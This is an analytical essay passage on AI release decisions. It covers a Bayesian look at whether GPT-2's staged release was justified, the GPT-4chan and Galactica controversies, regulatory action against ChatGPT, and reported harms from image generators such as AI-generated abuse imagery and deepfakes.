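Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. If forecasters give a 10% chance of rain and the day stays dry, they were not wrong, and carrying an umbrella may still have been sensible. The claims also need different evidence. We need records of what people did with GPT-2 to find out whether it was harmless. We need a stated probability, and preferably a series of similar forecasts, to check calibration. To judge the decision, we need to know what OpenAI knew in February 2019, what drawbacks the delay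 had and how much harm a delay could prevent.

### What a lack of reported harm tells us about the system

Imagine a developer who believes there is a 20% chance that releasing a model will do serious harm. If it does, there is a 70% chance that nobody will notice. If the model is harmless, there is a 98% chance that no reports of harm will appear, and a 2% chance that people will blame the model for something it did not cause. These numbers are invented. After a quiet year, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

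chance of harm given silence = (0.20 × 0.70) ÷ (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.98) ≈ 0.15.

So the developer should lower the estimate only slightly, from 20% to about 15%. If monitoring would miss serious harm only 10% of the time, the same silence would lower the estimate to about 2.5%. Counting cases may make the reason easier to see. Suppose there are 1,000 such releases, of which 200 are harmful and 800 harmless.

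| | Monitoring misses 70% of harm | Monitoring misses 10% of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful releases with no reports | 140 | 20 |
| Harmless releases with no reports | 784 | 784 |
| Share of quiet releases that are harmful | 15% | 2.5% |

Even with poor monitoring, a report of harm would change the developer's estimate far more than silence does. Reports would follow 60 of the harmful releases and 16 of the harmless ones, so a report would raise the estimate from 20% to 79%. Watching for longer also helps, but only if each new search could find what the earlier ones missed. Seven independent rounds of the poor monitoring with no reports would lower the estimate to about 2.3%, while seven rounds that all miss the same harms would lower it little more than one round does.

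OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2 in 2019 was probably fairly poor. The company could not see what people did with the published weights, and a spam email doesn't identify the program that wrote it. OpenAI also had to guess which kinds of misuse to look for. After nearly two years of running GPT-3 as a service, it reported that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most".

An uneventful release is good evidence against a disaster but weaker evidence against small, scattered misuse, which covers much of what OpenAI listed in its GPT-2 announcement. If someone had swung an election with GPT-2, investigators would probably have found out by now, but thousands of small frauds and fake reviews could have escaped notice. Slow harms are also hard to pin down. If readers gradually stop trusting what strangers write online, nobody can date the damage or trace it to one model.

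The date of the release weakens the inference further. By November 2019, when OpenAI released the full model, other developers had published larger ones, so a propagandist who wanted a text generator did not need OpenAI's. The uneventful release is therefore better evidence about the risk of adding one more model to those already available than about what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full weights in February, when there was no public equivalent.

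A delay can also prevent harm, and people may then cite the lack of harm as evidence that the delay was unnecessary. Lawfare noted that the partners due to receive the larger versions of GPT-2 were also developing countermeasures to malicious use. If such countermeasures work, a release will look harmless because the developer waited. This explanation is weak for GPT-2, because the main defence, automatic detection, fell short of OpenAI's own target, and OpenAI did not report that detection had stopped any malicious campaign.

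### How many quiet releases it takes to fault a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives each of a series of releases a 5% chance of serious harm, and any harm would come to light. After 20 uneventful releases the forecast is still plausible, because if 5% were correct, such a run would happen 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). It would take about 60 uneventful releases to push that figure below 5%. If the forecast had been 50%, five would be enough.

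It takes more uneventful releases to discredit a cautious warning than a confident one. The newspaper headlines that called GPT-2 too dangerous to release implied a lot of confidence, so even one uneventful release counts heavily against them. OpenAI had said it was unsure but gave no probability, so nobody can calculate how far off it was. OpenAI therefore can't be shown to have been badly calibrated, but it deserves little credit for that.

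### When a needless delay is still a good decision

Suppose a release has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 100, in whatever unit we like, and a delay would avert 30% of that loss. The delay is then worth

0.05 × 100 × 0.30 = 1.5.

If a delay costs 1, the developer should delay. Over 100 such decisions, the delays would cost 100 and prevent an expected loss of 150. But in about 95 of them nothing would have gone wrong, and those delays will look needless afterwards. In the other five, most of the harm happens despite the delay, so some people will say the delay failed. A developer could follow this sensible policy for 20 releases and have a 36% chance that none of them would have been harmful.

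Delaying a release is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 1 in 30, or about 3.3%, so the quality of monitoring can change the decision. Suppose a developer starts with an estimate of 20% and then sees no harm for a year. Close monitoring can bring the estimate down to 2.5%, which is low enough to stop delaying. If the monitoring was poor, the estimate is still 15%, and the developer has to continue a delay that may be pointless. In a staged release, this evidence comes from the smaller models, so it applies to the next model only to the extent that they are similar.

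The result is sensitive to the share of harm that a delay averts. If the delay averts 10% of the harm instead of 30%, it is worth only 0.5 and the developer should release. In February 2019 the EFF argued that no finite delay would lessen the risks, and that they would grow as powerful institutions reproduced the work while the public was kept from understanding it. That puts the share at zero or lower. This is a better objection to OpenAI's decision than the uneventful release that followed, because the EFF could make it without knowing the outcome. The limited results of the staged release also lend it some support.

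The downside of a precaution also depends on how easily it can be undone. A developer can end a delay whenever it likes, but some precautions are harder to reverse. Looking back on GPT-2 in 2024, Jack Clark warned that "Policy is a ratchet" and that governments rarely give back powers, as Willison quoted him. On that view, an uneventful release may justify a company that waited nine months and still count against a permanent law based on the same fear.

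### A warning that no outcome can count against

Critics have a strong reply, which is that a warning that fits every outcome gives the public no information about the model. If harm follows a release, the people who gave the warning say they were right. If it doesn't, they can say that the probability was always low, that the precaution worked, or that nobody has noticed the harm yet. The formula above makes the problem worse, since anyone can use it to justify a delay by naming a large enough loss. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion makes a delay worth 300.

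The critics are right about the logic, as the Bayesian example shows. With poor monitoring, there is a 92.4% chance of no reports of harm, and their absence lowers the estimate from 20% to 15.2%. There is a 7.6% chance of reports, and they raise the estimate to 78.9%. Weighted by those chances, the two results average exactly 20%, and the weighted average equals the starting estimate whatever numbers are chosen. Someone who would treat reported harm as support for a warning must therefore lose some confidence in the warning when no reports come, even if only a little.

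To meet the objection, whoever gives a warning has to commit to some details before the release:

- what the harm is, who would cause it, and how large it must be to count
- how likely it is, and by what date
- where evidence of it would appear, and how likely observers are to miss it
- what the precaution costs, and how much of the harm it should prevent
- which results would end the precaution and which would extend it
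- who will judge the results

For example, OpenAI could have written in February 2019 that it saw a 10% chance of someone using the full model to run at least 1,000 fake accounts within a year of its release. It could have added that social media companies would detect such a network two times out of three. A year with no such network detected would then have lowered the estimate from 10% to about 4%, if we ignore false alarms, and everyone could have seen how much this weakened the warning.

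OpenAI did some of this. It named the misuses in February and said in August what might change its plan, though it gave no numbers. In November it treated the small rise in credibility scores as a reason to release the model, but it had not said beforehand how large a rise would have been a reason not to. It also judged the results itself. The EFF doubted that a single research organisation could objectively evaluate the effects of its own work, and wanted independent researchers to reach some consensus before such decisions. Howard, who leaned towards release, agreed with OpenAI that analysing malicious use requires people from several disciplines who know the history of related fields.

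Some honest warnings can't fully meet this standard. If a warning forecasts a 1% chance of disaster per release, it would take about 300 quiet releases to provide strong evidence against it, and by then the models would have changed too much to compare. People can instead test the steps that lead to the harm, such as whether readers believe the text, how much a page of it costs, and whether anyone has tried to use it. The Cornell surveys tested the first of these for GPT-2. If every step proves harder than the warning assumed, the warning has lost support, even though a disaster was never likely in that period.

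### The 2025 dispute over GPT-2

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used to picture the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all mental work, as a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing systems. If that were true, developers could only practice for the jump by treating the systems of the day with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said was its approach to GPT-2. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and so preferred iterative deployment, which means releasing each system and learning from its use how to make the next one safe.

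Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and had since left OpenAI, objected on X. According to Nolan, he said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He rejected the suggestion that the caution was unnecessary, and recalled that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it at the time. His defence relies on what people knew in 2019, so later events cannot refute it, although someone could still argue that OpenAI misjudged the evidence it had.

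OpenAI and Brundage disagree mainly about why OpenAI was cautious, and less about how dangerous GPT-2 was. The published record mostly supports Brundage. In 2019 OpenAI cited only the risk of misuse, and even the 2025 post gives "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for holding the model back. OpenAI is right that the caution was partly practice for later models, since it said in November 2019 that it wanted to give developers of more powerful models a test case. But such practice is useful whether progress comes suddenly or gradually. Brundage was defending his own work, and the public documents can't show what his colleagues privately believed.

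Brundage also feared that OpenAI was setting a burden of proof under which people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to act, and would otherwise "just keep shipping". A developer with that rule would never delay in the worked example above, where a 5% chance of harm was enough to justify delay. The worry is reasonable, but OpenAI also wrote in the post that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it might restrict some future systems to trusted users.

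Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always be so similar. GPT-2's quiet release is therefore evidence about the next model only if that model is much like GPT-2. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute added that a gradual rollout can expose the public to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them.

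The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepted that the full release of GPT-2 had led to "nothing" but still defended OpenAI's decision to release it in stages. He argued that critics in 2019 wanted the full weights published at once, even though the model was a large advance and nobody understood what its effects might be. In his view, the staged release let OpenAI test whether the model was harmless while it could still stop. "The concerns look silly now, but that's hindsight," he wrote. He worried more about the lesson people would draw, because anyone who waits for visible harm from an exponentially improving technology will respond too late.

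This is largely right about the decision, but Mowshowitz overstates how much control OpenAI had. He says the company could test the model while still able to turn it off, but OpenAI could not recall the weights it had already released. It could only decline to publish the next size up. Mowshowitz himself says later in the essay that a developer can responsibly move faster when it keeps a model closed, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

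The passage on GPT-2 that Mowshowitz quoted also differs slightly from the one on OpenAI's page. His version has "disproportionate" instead of "outsized", and "didn't release the model" instead of "initially didn't". OpenAI seems to have edited the text. In the version he quoted, OpenAI comes closer to calling the decision a mistake.

A year later, OpenAI's chief executive recalled in *Our principles* that the company had been nervous about releasing GPT-2's weights because it was unsure how they would affect society (Altman, 2026). "Obviously in retrospect that was a misplaced worry," he wrote. He conceded that the feared harm did not come, but not that the worry was groundless in 2019. He added that the episode led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, which he ranked among the most important things it had figured out. That is much closer to Brundage's account than to OpenAI's of the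 year before, which had presented the caution over GPT-2 and iterative deployment as products of opposite views. Altman's account also adds a benefit that the worked example left out, because a delay that teaches a developer how to release later models has some value even if the first one was harmless.

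## Calls to take down GPT-4chan, Galactica and ChatGPT

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a forecast. In 2022 and 2023, critics of GPT-4chan, Galactica and ChatGPT gave examples of what had gone wrong with systems that people could already use. They wanted the system taken down or further releases stopped. Their complaints are easier to check than a forecast because anyone can look at the examples, but it is still hard to tell how much harm a system did and whether removing it helped.

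### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, who explains AI research on YouTube, published a video on 3 June 2022 about a model that imitated the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Many of the board's users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an openly available language model, on a published collection of 3.3 million threads from the board. He then had nine bots post the model's output there without telling anyone they were bots. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reported that, by his own count, they posted about 15,000 times in 24 hours, more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day. Over several days the total passed 30,000. Users grew suspicious because one person, apparently in the Seychelles, was posting all over the board at once.

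Kilcher kept the bots' code private but uploaded the model weights to Hugging Face. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Australia, objected that he had experimented on people without their consent, on a forum with many teenage users and a known risk of radicalisation. She also objected that anyone could now download the model and do the same. She did not oppose training and testing such a model, but she wanted researchers to register and describe their project before they got access, as they do for sensitive medical data.

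The evidence against GPT-4chan was mostly its own posts. In *Decision to Post*, a Hugging Face discussion, KCramer described prompting the model four times with harmless tweets. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Three of the four results were unacceptable, so she guessed that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic. Four trials are far too few to support that number, but Kilcher didn't dispute the general point. He had warned that "the model is quite vile", according to Fortune (2022).

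Hugging Face changed its position several times within days. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought the experiment was bad but the model was useful for research. He first kept the model available on condition that Kilcher's documentation warned about it and that visitors could not try it on the page. After more complaints, staff quickly released a feature for restricting access to a model, and soon afterwards they blocked all downloads. In a second discussion on the site, *Conditions for availability*, a staff member said the block was indefinite because the company could find no licence or access rule that would limit the model to research. He added that Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face weeks before the release and the company should have asked him to wait.

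The bots had already finished posting when Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, so the block could only affect what other people did next. By then users had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, volunteers were sharing copies through the Internet Archive, and the training data was still public. The block made the model harder to find but couldn't stop a determined person from using it.

On 21 June, after the block, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning the deployment. They asked researchers to censure Kilcher but did not call for anything to be taken down. By early July the statement had 360 signatures, including those of Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Joelle Pineau, a research director at Meta. The signatories accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but saw no justification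 of that kind for the bots. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quoted a dissenter, Dustin Tran of Google Brain, who also opposed unrestricted deployment but thought a mass condemnation of one independent researcher was excessive.

Kilcher replied that he had heard of "absolutely zero instances of actual harm". He challenged Oakden-Rayner to name one that GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words could not have caused. He also argued that the board was too toxic for his bots to make a difference, that the model was hard to aim at a particular target, and that writing the bots was the difficult part.

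This argument about marginal risk is fairly convincing for the 4chan board itself, but less so for the release of the weights. Andrey Kurenkov, who signed the statement and analysed the affair in The Gradient (2022), pointed out that someone who wanted a hate-speech bot no longer had to find the data or train the model. Kilcher conceded that releasing more information always has some effect but doubted that it was significant here, and neither he nor Kurenkov measured it.

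Kilcher was also asking for proof of harm within days of the release, when a lack of reports was little evidence that the model was harmless. Os Keyes of the University of Washington told Vice that the harm was foreseeable, so critics did not have to wait for it. Foreseeable harm is a good reason to criticise Kilcher's decision, but it doesn't show how much damage the model did. Kurenkov called Kilcher's actions harmful and unethical only "to some extent". The best-documented harm to a named person came from people, who sent Oakden-Rayner transphobic abuse after she spoke out. Kilcher condemned the abuse.

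The benefits were doubtful too. Kilcher and Delangue both cited GPT-4chan's score on TruthfulQA, which was slightly higher than GPT-3's. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. On the multiple-choice version, both models did worse than random guessing because they had learned those misconceptions. Kurenkov suggested that the extra training had made GPT-4chan forget some of them and answer more randomly, which would raise its score without making it more truthful. Kilcher later told The Verge that if he had to criticise himself, it would be for starting the project at all (*YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile*, 2022).

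### Galactica

Five months later Meta, whose research director had signed the statement against Kilcher, had to withdraw a public demonstration of its language model Galactica. The model was trained on scientific material that included 48 million papers, and Meta advertised that it could summarise research, solve mathematical problems, write encyclopedia articles and annotate proteins.

The technical paper, *Galactica* (2022), reported impressive results for the time. The largest version of the model, with 120 billion parameters, solved 20.4% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 8.8% for a Google model more than four times its size. It also scored 68.2% on a test of equations, compared with 49.0% for GPT-3. But Galactica still got about four in five of the mathematics problems and nearly a third of the equations wrong, and a reader of the demonstration's polished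 articles could not tell which parts were wrong.

Scientists who tried Galactica complained that it produced biased and false text that looked real, which Silicon Republic summed up as "pseudo-science". They feared that people would believe such text or pass it off as research. They gave examples of the output but did not show that it had misled anyone. Some examples came from people who were trying to make the model look foolish. Ross Taylor, who led the project, recalled that one user asked for a theorem on finding a girlfriend. Responses to such absurd requests are weak evidence of the danger to an honest user. Invented references are more serious, because a student who asks for a source in good faith may get one that doesn't exist.

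In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor gave Nathan Lambert a technical reason for the false references. During training, a special marker showed the model where each citation began, so that it would learn to supply the right paper at that point. He said this worked well, but for the demonstration the team raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, which improved the prose but made the citations worse. If he is right, a lower temperature would have reduced one of the main faults, but not removed the scientific errors in the text.

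On 17 November 2022, about three days after the launch, the Meta team behind Galactica announced that it had paused the demonstration. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reported that researchers could still get the models. Pausing only the demonstration was a reasonable response to the complaint, because casual visitors to the website were the people most likely to be misled. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was annoyed. "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" he wrote on Twitter.

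Meta's staff have since given somewhat different accounts. Pineau said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that Galactica was "absolutely a research project" and never meant as a product. She said that the public had expected too much of it, and that Meta took it down so that nobody would be misled into relying on it. She regretted that it had come without a guide to responsible use. But Taylor told Lambert that the team had product plans from the start, including an agreement with Overleaf, a website where scientists write papers, to build an assistant that would suggest citations. The demonstration may have been research, as Pineau said, but people who thought Meta wanted scientists to write papers with the model had some basis for thinking so.

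Taylor was more critical of the launch itself. In a post that Willison (2023) reproduced, he wrote that his team of eight was overstretched and had released a base model "without checks". A base model is trained only to continue text, not to respond to people. The team had counted on four disclaimers about false output to make this acceptable. It also wanted to see what scientists would ask and use their questions in later training. In 2024 he still called the criticism overblown, and hinted that the true reasons for the withdrawal would shock people, but said he might not be free to discuss them. It is therefore uncertain how far the public outcry caused the withdrawal.

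### Why ChatGPT stayed online

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after Meta paused Galactica. Like Galactica, ChatGPT produced confident, well-written falsehoods, but OpenAI did not withdraw it. By one estimate, it had 100 million monthly users within two months.

One possible explanation is that ChatGPT was more accurate, but there is little evidence for this. Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica made things up less often than other models because of its scientific training, but she gave no figures. The Galactica paper compared the model with GPT-3 because ChatGPT did not yet exist. Taylor doubted that a better model would have helped him.

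Both companies warned their users. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that ChatGPT could give plausible but wrong answers and that this was hard to fix, and Meta put its four disclaimers on Galactica's page. But the companies had promised different things. Meta told people to use Galactica for scientific writing, where a false statement defeats the purpose, while warning them that it made false statements. Many people used ChatGPT for tasks where accuracy matters less, such as drafting a letter or a poem.

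Taylor put much of the blame on Meta's reputation, which had suffered from the company's association with the 2016 American election. He thought the breakthrough could never have come from a large technology company. The reception of Meta's next language model, Llama, is some evidence against this, because researchers welcomed it enthusiastically only three months later. But Meta initially offered Llama only to researchers who filled in a form, so the general public had no demonstration to ridicule. LeCun said Meta had added the form because of the abuse it received over Galactica. Someone leaked the weights anyway, a week after the release.

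The format probably mattered as well. Galactica worked best when a user typed a heading and let it write the article underneath, and the result looked finished. ChatGPT answered in a conversation, so a user could question a claim or ask for another version. Taylor thought this was a large part of ChatGPT's success. The difference in format would also explain why Galactica alarmed scientists so much, because a finished article with references can be mistaken for real research when someone passes it on. The difference was one of degree, though, since ChatGPT would also write an article if asked.

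The format and Meta's promises together seem the best explanation, but nobody can separate their effects with only one launch of each kind. ChatGPT's popularity doesn't show that the scientists were wrong about false references, since people can find a tool useful and still be misled by it. Pineau remarked that a year later such errors would hardly have been news, which shows that the public had got used to errors that developers hadn't fixed. Removing Galactica had little lasting effect, because within two weeks anyone who wanted fluent but unreliable scientific text could get it from OpenAI.

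### The Italian order

The first serious attempt to stop ChatGPT concerned personal data more than bad science. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) recounts that on 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

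The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on such a scale to train its models and had not properly informed the people concerned. It also objected that ChatGPT made false statements about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. The evidence for these charges varied. OpenAI acknowledged the leak of conversation titles, and anyone could confirm the missing age check by opening an account. Whether the training was lawful depended on how one interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The Garante did not have to show that anyone had lost money or suffered abuse, because the GDPR protects people's control over their data.

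In April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, and let people object to training on their data and have false statements about themselves corrected or deleted. It also had to ask users their age and rely on a different legal justification for the training. OpenAI made enough of these changes for ChatGPT to return to Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after the order.

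The changes gave people in Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, even if they had never used ChatGPT. But the age check relied on the date of birth that a user typed in, so a child could easily get past it. OpenAI also said that it was technically unable to correct false statements inside the model, and offered deletion instead. Still, the order stopped the service until OpenAI changed it, an effect that critics of GPT-4chan and Galactica could not match. This was possible because OpenAI had never released ChatGPT's weights.

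The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It also told the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). The charges again concerned the legal basis for training, the information OpenAI gave to users and the lack of age checks. The Garante also faulted OpenAI for not notifying it of the March 2023 leak.

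The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the judge decided the case on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged violations. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the annulment, described the court as overturning the substance of the decision, but the full reasoning, which came out in late May, does not support that description.

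Under the GDPR, a company with its main European office in one member state answers mainly to that state's regulator. OpenAI had no office in the European Union when the Garante issued its order in 2023, but it later opened one in Ireland. Gupta writes in *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* that the Irish authority had become the lead regulator and was still scrutinising the company. The annulment therefore doesn't show that OpenAI obeyed the law in 2023, but critics can no longer cite the fine as an official finding that it broke the law.

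### The complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission

On the day of the Italian order, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. In its complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), the group asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, block further commercial releases of GPT-4 and require safeguards. It also wanted independent experts to assess future GPT products before release. Its main demand, a halt to new releases, fell short of asking OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT.

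CAIDP filed the complaint a day after the pause letter became public, and its president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed that letter. But Fortune (2023) reported that CAIDP had announced its plan ten days earlier, so the complaint was not a reaction to the letter.

CAIDP alleged that GPT-4 was biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. Its best evidence was about privacy. It cited the exposed conversations and a researcher's discovery that an attacker could take over a user's account and read their chat history and billing details, as The Express Tribune reported. These faults were in the service around the model, so OpenAI could repair them without withdrawing GPT-4.

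Other parts of the complaint were closer to forecasts. The Futurum Group's *CAIDP Files Complaint with FTC Against OpenAI’s GPT-4* lists scenarios in which criminals with little technical skill use the model to write malicious software, or the model fails to notice a danger to a child. CAIDP also quoted OpenAI's warning that AI systems could entrench particular beliefs and make them harder to challenge. Such a warning from a developer is good evidence that a risk deserves attention, but it doesn't show that the harm has happened.

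The legal argument also had a weakness. CAIDP said GPT-4 met none of the standards in the FTC's guidance, under which AI should be transparent, explainable, fair and empirically sound, but that guidance is not law. To stop a product, the FTC would normally have to show that the company's conduct was unfair or deceptive under the Federal Trade Commission Act.

The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023. CAIDP (2023) said that the agency's questions closely followed the issues in its complaint, although CAIDP had an interest in seeing it that way. By November, CAIDP was urging the FTC to act on what the agency had found. The FTC did not order a halt, and OpenAI later released stronger models. In October 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another campaign group, filed its own complaint, *In re OpenAI* (2024), again asking the FTC to investigate the company and seek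 an injunction.

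## Warnings about image generators and what followed

In 2022, OpenAI, Google and the London start-up Stability AI each presented a program that turns a written description into a picture. These image generators learn from at least hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, many copied from the web. All three companies acknowledged that people might misuse the programs, but they made very different decisions about release.

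### Three release decisions

In April 2022 OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a small group of artists, researchers and other trusted users, and in May it began adding up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. It did not release the model's weights. A few months earlier, it had released only a smaller version of a predecessor, trained on filtered images (*GLIDE*, 2021).

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* describes the other safeguards. The company removed the most explicit pictures from the training data so that the model would learn little about them. It checked requests and uploaded pictures against rules that banned violent, adult and political content, and tried to keep the model from producing realistic faces of real people. At first it also asked users not to share any realistic faces. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*, the company feared that people would use fake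 pictures of celebrities and politicians for fraud, and it relaxed the rule once it believed it could block such pictures.

*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that early users had made over 3 million images. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared, and its reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared every image, OpenAI would have flagged fewer than 1,500 and confirmed at most about 450 as violations. But these were selected users who knew OpenAI could close their accounts, so the figures are weak evidence of how the public would behave. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (OpenAI, 2022) reported that 1.5 million people were making more than 2 million images a day when OpenAI dropped the waiting list in September.

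Google published papers about two image generators, Imagen in May and Parti in June, but released neither model. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the Imagen paper, cites harassment and misinformation as reasons for withholding the code and a public demonstration. It discusses the training data at greater length. Some of the data came from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images in which an outside audit had found pornography and racist slurs. Google's tests suggested that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. The model was also worse at drawing people than other subjects. For these reasons, Google judged Imagen unsuitable for public use "at this time".

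Google Research gave similar reasons for withholding Parti and was more explicit about deepfakes, realistic fake pictures or recordings of real people. It said it would not release the model "without further safeguards in place". Google implied a condition for release in both cases but named no test that the data or safeguards had to pass. It later put newer versions of Imagen into public products.

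Stability AI published the weights of its Stable Diffusion model on 22 August. Training had cost about $600,000, and the weights took up only 4.2 gigabytes, so people could run the model at home on fairly cheap hardware, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* stated that users were responsible under the licence for legal and ethical use. The package included a filter for unwanted pictures, which users could "readily" adjust. According to Axios, the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told an interviewer that apart from illegal content "there is minimal filtering, and it is on the user". He defended open release as a matter of free expression and didn't want a few large companies to decide what people could draw.

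### The Eshoo letter and Stability's answer

A month after the release, Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to the US national security adviser and the White House science office. In the letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, she called the release unsafe and asked the officials to use any powers they had, including export controls, against it and similar releases. She compared AI models to nuclear materials, which can be used to produce energy or commit atrocities.

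Some of the harms she described had already happened. People had posted pictures of violently beaten Asian women in chat rooms, and 4chan users were sharing generated pornography, some of it depicting real people. She thought it "both plausible and probable" that users had made sexual images of minors, but conceded that nobody could know how many, because people ran the model on their own computers. She also quoted Mostaque telling users to make offensive material on their own processors once the model was released. Her claim that Stability took "no discernable steps" to prevent misuse was too strong, since she mentions the licence and the filter in the same letter. She was right that anyone with the code could get around the filter.

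Ryan Khurana, who worked for a company that made AI images, rebutted the warnings in *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), published by the Foundation for American Innovation. He argued that the law should punish people who misuse a general tool, as it would if they had used Photoshop, and should not restrict the tool in advance. He also expected open models to help people build software that detects illegal pictures. Punishing misuse is a reasonable default for most tools, but it works less well when offenders create illegal pictures privately, because the police have to find them first, and a later conviction doesn't remove the pictures from circulation.

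Stability's clearest answer was to release Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, which made sexual images and pictures of celebrities harder to produce. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reported that Mostaque told users the company could allow pictures of children or pornography, but not both. Stability therefore removed sexual material from the training data. This came close to accepting Eshoo's main concern two months after her letter, although the company did not accept her remedy. In May 2023 it still told the US Senate, in *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight*, that open models improve safety because outsiders can examine them. The US government did not put export controls on Stable Diffusion.

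The new version did not affect copies of the old one that people already had. Runway, which had helped develop the model, had also published version 1.5 in October 2022. When American prosecutors charged a man in 2024 over generated sexual images of minors, Stability said it "did not approve the release" of the earlier model involved, according to Fortune (2024). That could be true of version 1.5, but not of the August release, which Stability announced itself.

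### What people predicted

The most detailed warning came in late 2022 from Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, they argued that fake intimate pictures were the most striking danger, because making them with the new models took far less skill, time and source material than with older methods. They complained that politicians worried mainly about fake news, which threatened politicians themselves, while police told victims of sexual fakes to "go offline".

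| Harm | Who named it in 2022 | How they described it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real adults without consent | Eshoo; Casper and colleagues | Already happening |
| Sexual images of children | Eshoo | Probable, but impossible to count |
| Political fakes and disinformation | OpenAI, Google, Eshoo, Casper and colleagues | A risk, with little evidence so far |
| Harm to artists | Eshoo; Casper and colleagues | Mainly a copyright problem |

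### Sexual images of children

Eshoo's guess about children was correct. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, published its first study of AI-generated images. Users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. The charity's analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and found that 2,978 broke British law.

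The charity's figures have since risen steeply. It confirmed 51 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2023 and 245 in 2024, and a single report can contain many images. In January 2026 it said its analysts had found 3,440 AI-generated videos during 2025, compared with 13 the year before. These figures cover only what the analysts found, not the total amount. Some of the increase may come from better searching, but that alone is unlikely to explain a more than 260-fold rise in videos in one year.

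In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported finding 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a successor to the collection Google had worried about. Outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION-5B indexed more than five billion pictures, and developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. LAION, the German non-profit behind the collection, took it offline. The finding supports Google's decision not to release a product built on web data that nobody had properly checked, though it doesn't establish how much these images affected what Stable Diffusion could produce.

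### Sexual images of adults

In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. One post got more than 45 million views before X removed it, about 17 hours after it appeared. The news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft's image generator, which ran on the company's own computers. Microsoft then tightened its filters. The case got wide attention because Swift was famous, but Casper and his co-authors had described the same kind of abuse of private individuals.

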